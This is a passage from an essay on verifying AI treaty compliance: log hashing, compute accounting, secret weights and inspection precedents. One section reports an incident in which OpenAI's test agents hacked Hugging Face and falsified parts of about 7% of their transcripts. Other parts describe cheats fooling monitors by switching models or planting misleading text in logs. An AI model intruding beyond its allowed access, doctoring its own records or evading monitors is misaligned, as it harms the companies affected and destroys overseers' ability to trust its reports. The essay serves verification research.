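Hardware faults will cause some mismatches. Baker and colleagues cite rates of about one to thirty memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. If those rates hold for AI chips, 100,000 chips running all year would have between one and 26 errors. If the fault was in the checking equipment, the mismatch will disappear when the segment is rerun. A fault in the original computation is harder to identify, because every honest rerun will differ from the record, as it would if the state had lied. Investigators would then have to look at the pattern of mismatches. Faults should be rare and cluster on particular chips, whereas a false record would probably differ from the reruns wherever the state had something to hide.

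An agreement would soon collapse if it treated every mismatch as cheating, but excusing them all would invite cheating. Cankaya wants both sides to run the system honestly first to learn which false alarms to expect. A state accused of cheating could also cite figures from that trial in its defense.

### Computers that nobody declared

A tap records nothing about a computer it isn't connected to. For known data centres, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, which resembles the IAEA's accounting for uranium:

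unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours used − chip-hours that the declared work needed

Meters can measure how many chip-hours a state used. The number its declared work needed depends on how efficiently the chips ran, which can vary from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the declared work would need all of them at 50% efficiency. If the state's engineers secretly reached 60%, the work took only 6 million chip-hours, leaving 1.2 million available for undeclared work. Inspectors can close that gap by assuming high efficiency, but then an honest state with mediocre engineers will be unable to account for all its chip-hours.

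The procedure does not cover hidden data centres. Harack and colleagues would look for them with satellite images, intelligence and tracking of chip sales, and they assume that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites. Staff may be the best source of information about hidden sites. Baker and colleagues suggest that the state regularly send employees to an office that the inspectors control, each for a visit of the same length, so that nobody can tell who reported something.

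Military data centres raise the opposite problem, because a state may admit that they exist but refuse to say where they are. Harack and colleagues suggest fitting them into shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container once, and it would then send verification data from a secret location. This would preserve continuity of knowledge about equipment that inspectors could not find, but the data might reveal the location. For example, a government could set off a small tremor and time its arrival at the container's sensors. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative.

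### Secret weights and the model in use

In the checking room, a device that the inspectors trust must process the state's weights. Cankaya therefore allows almost no leakage there and warns that even a few bits could matter. Human inspectors are a greater risk, because nobody can wipe their memory. Harack and colleagues consider letting inspectors see selected material but send out only a yes or no answer to each question. The inspectors might then be barred for years from working for any government or major AI company.

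Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the room, because they convince inspectors that a result is correct without showing them the inputs. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). At that speed, 300 random checks would take just under three days. Proving time grows roughly with the square root of model size, so the same checks on a model 100 times larger would take about four weeks of computing, spread over several chips because one couldn't hold the model. Proving time is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears. But the proofs use whole numbers, and reproducing a real chip's rounding inside a proof is still an open problem.

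Inspectors also need to know that the model they tested is the one people use. Companies often compress a model before release by storing each weight less precisely, which changes the file's hash. The state should commit to both versions and let the checking room repeat the compression. Inspectors can then recompute answers recorded by the taps to see whether the committed weights produce them. Baker and colleagues warn that dishonest code could switch to a safer model for safety questions, which is a reason to sample ordinary users' traffic as well.

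A blind control would strengthen this. Inspectors could buy access as ordinary customers, save the answers and later ask the state for the matching segments of the record. If an answer had no matching segment, a computer not covered by the taps must have produced it.

Cankaya considers an approved model doing forbidden work, such as running a fraud campaign, the hardest violation to catch. Every hash will match and every rerun will succeed, so detecting it requires judging the content of the records. With millions of records a day, other AI programs would have to do this, and a cheat could plant text in the logs to mislead them.

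### The records of the July 2026 incident

A recent investigation of AI records was not carried out under a treaty. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had been testing (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July.

OpenAI held most of the evidence, including the agents' transcripts and their messages to each other. It had saved some of this before knowing it was important. On 5 July, while dealing with an earlier failure the agents had caused, OpenAI staff took the affected server offline and preserved the server's storage, according to the company's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face, the victim, had its own evidence and wrote a separate technical account (Fortune, 2026).

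OpenAI then invited outside organisations to help. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate OpenAI's findings. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

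OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, including the dates in scope, which METR gives as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) give 7 to 13 July. The difference had little effect, since nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. But an accused party would look for this kind of discrepancy between published accounts of an investigation's scope.

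OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. The investigators had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR said the other redactions were not important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

The investigators could check an agent's transcript against what it posted to the other agents, and they could ask for more data. When they complained that the transcripts were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a fuller set, which corrected a misreading of who had organised much of the activity. They still could not show that the data was complete, and METR acknowledged that a small part of the relevant activity was missing from it. There was also so much data that they had to leave much of the reading to AI programs, which were often unreliable.

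METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that a transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. A hash made afterwards would have preserved the false version. Custody of an agent's record therefore has to begin with equipment that the agent cannot alter.

METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming it was outside METR's scope. The best independent check would be to compare OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's, since the agents' actions should appear in both. Because the two companies have different interests, a match would be the same kind of evidence as the matching soil samples from opposing sides at Khan Shaykhun.

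A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to OpenAI's restrictions and asked for the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes. METR had itself called for companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, ideally through independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would reply that OpenAI came forward voluntarily, and METR admits that it tried not to discourage other companies from doing the same. Under a treaty, access would be an obligation, so this consideration would no longer apply.

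### Who could be a designated laboratory

An organisation like METR has the skills to read transcripts, but the OPCW would not designate a laboratory that depended on the accused for data, working space and analytical tools. An AI equivalent of a designated laboratory would need its own computers and analysis models, because a model supplied by one side might fail to detect that side's violations.

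The OPCW's proficiency tests would be easy to adapt to AI verification. Organisers could give each candidate a set of logs, some genuine and some with planted falsehoods, and fail any candidate that accused an honest developer. Like the OPCW, they should give credit only for findings backed by enough evidence for others to repeat them. The tests would have to change often, because cheats would learn from old ones.

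Neutrality is harder to arrange because few countries design advanced AI chips, so a laboratory in a neutral country might still run on American or Chinese ones. Cankaya's arrangement, in which a simple trusted computer checks a fast untrusted one, would reduce that dependence. Using two laboratories with chips from rival suppliers would reduce it further.

### The case against copying the IAEA

Unlike the IAEA's full safeguards, an AI agreement would have to bind the leading powers, and each would be inspecting a rival as strong as itself. The closest precedents may be arms-control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Harack and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which achieved high certainty after years of negotiation about one narrow kind of activity.

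The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little, so the IAEA can set a fixed "significant quantity". But better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for an AI model to reach a given ability, so a computing threshold set today could be far too high in two years. Uranium also leaves dust that inspectors can swipe, whereas a deleted log may leave no trace.

Baker and colleagues warn that inspection might expose secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. An agency with access to every large AI data centre would be a tempting target for spies, including those of its own member states.

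These are good reasons not to copy the institution, but weaker reasons not to borrow its methods. Chips, unlike data and algorithms, are specialised and need large buildings, so inspectors can count them much as they count fuel rods. Baker and colleagues borrow two IAEA practices for their meters. Inspectors read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner may open a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions. For secret weights, which inspectors must check without seeing, a better nuclear precedent is the information barrier, a device that measures a warhead behind a screen and shows inspectors only whether it passed.

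### When a state says that someone forged its logs

Suppose inspectors pick a segment recorded on 3 May, and checks on all three clusters show that it belongs to a forbidden training run. The state replies that someone forged its logs.

If the claim is that somebody altered the file after 3 May, it is wrong, because the file the state has just produced still matches the hash both sides received that day.

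The state may instead claim that the traffic recorded by the inspectors' tap was fabricated. The state's own records can be used to check this, because it was supposed to recompute every hash from its own copy. It has a strong case if it noted a mismatch on 3 May and complained, but if it noted a match, it has to explain why its own equipment produced the same hash as forged traffic. An agreement should set a deadline for such complaints, perhaps a week, so that a state can't wait for a bad result before reporting a mismatch.

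It cannot easily blame the checking room, because one of the three clusters was its own and no result would have come out unless that cluster had agreed.

The best remaining explanation is that an intruder sent false traffic through the cable. Every hash would then be genuine, as with uranium that someone planted before the inspectors came, so the investigators would have to check whether the chips did the work. Suppose the log describes 1,000 chips training for ten days. At about 700 watts each, they would have used about 168 megawatt-hours. If the sealed meters show the chips were nearly idle, the state is probably right. If the electricity use matches the log hour by hour, the run happened, and the intruder would have needed control of the chips as well as the cable.

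Inspectors would still have to establish who gave the order. A foreign intruder or a rogue employee could have started a real run on the state's machines, just as OpenAI's agents did unwanted things on OpenAI's machines. The evidence would have to come from records of who entered the building and which accounts launched the job, and from private interviews with the engineers. Ten days of work on 1,000 chips would be hard to miss, so inspectors could also fairly ask why nobody at the data centre had reported it.
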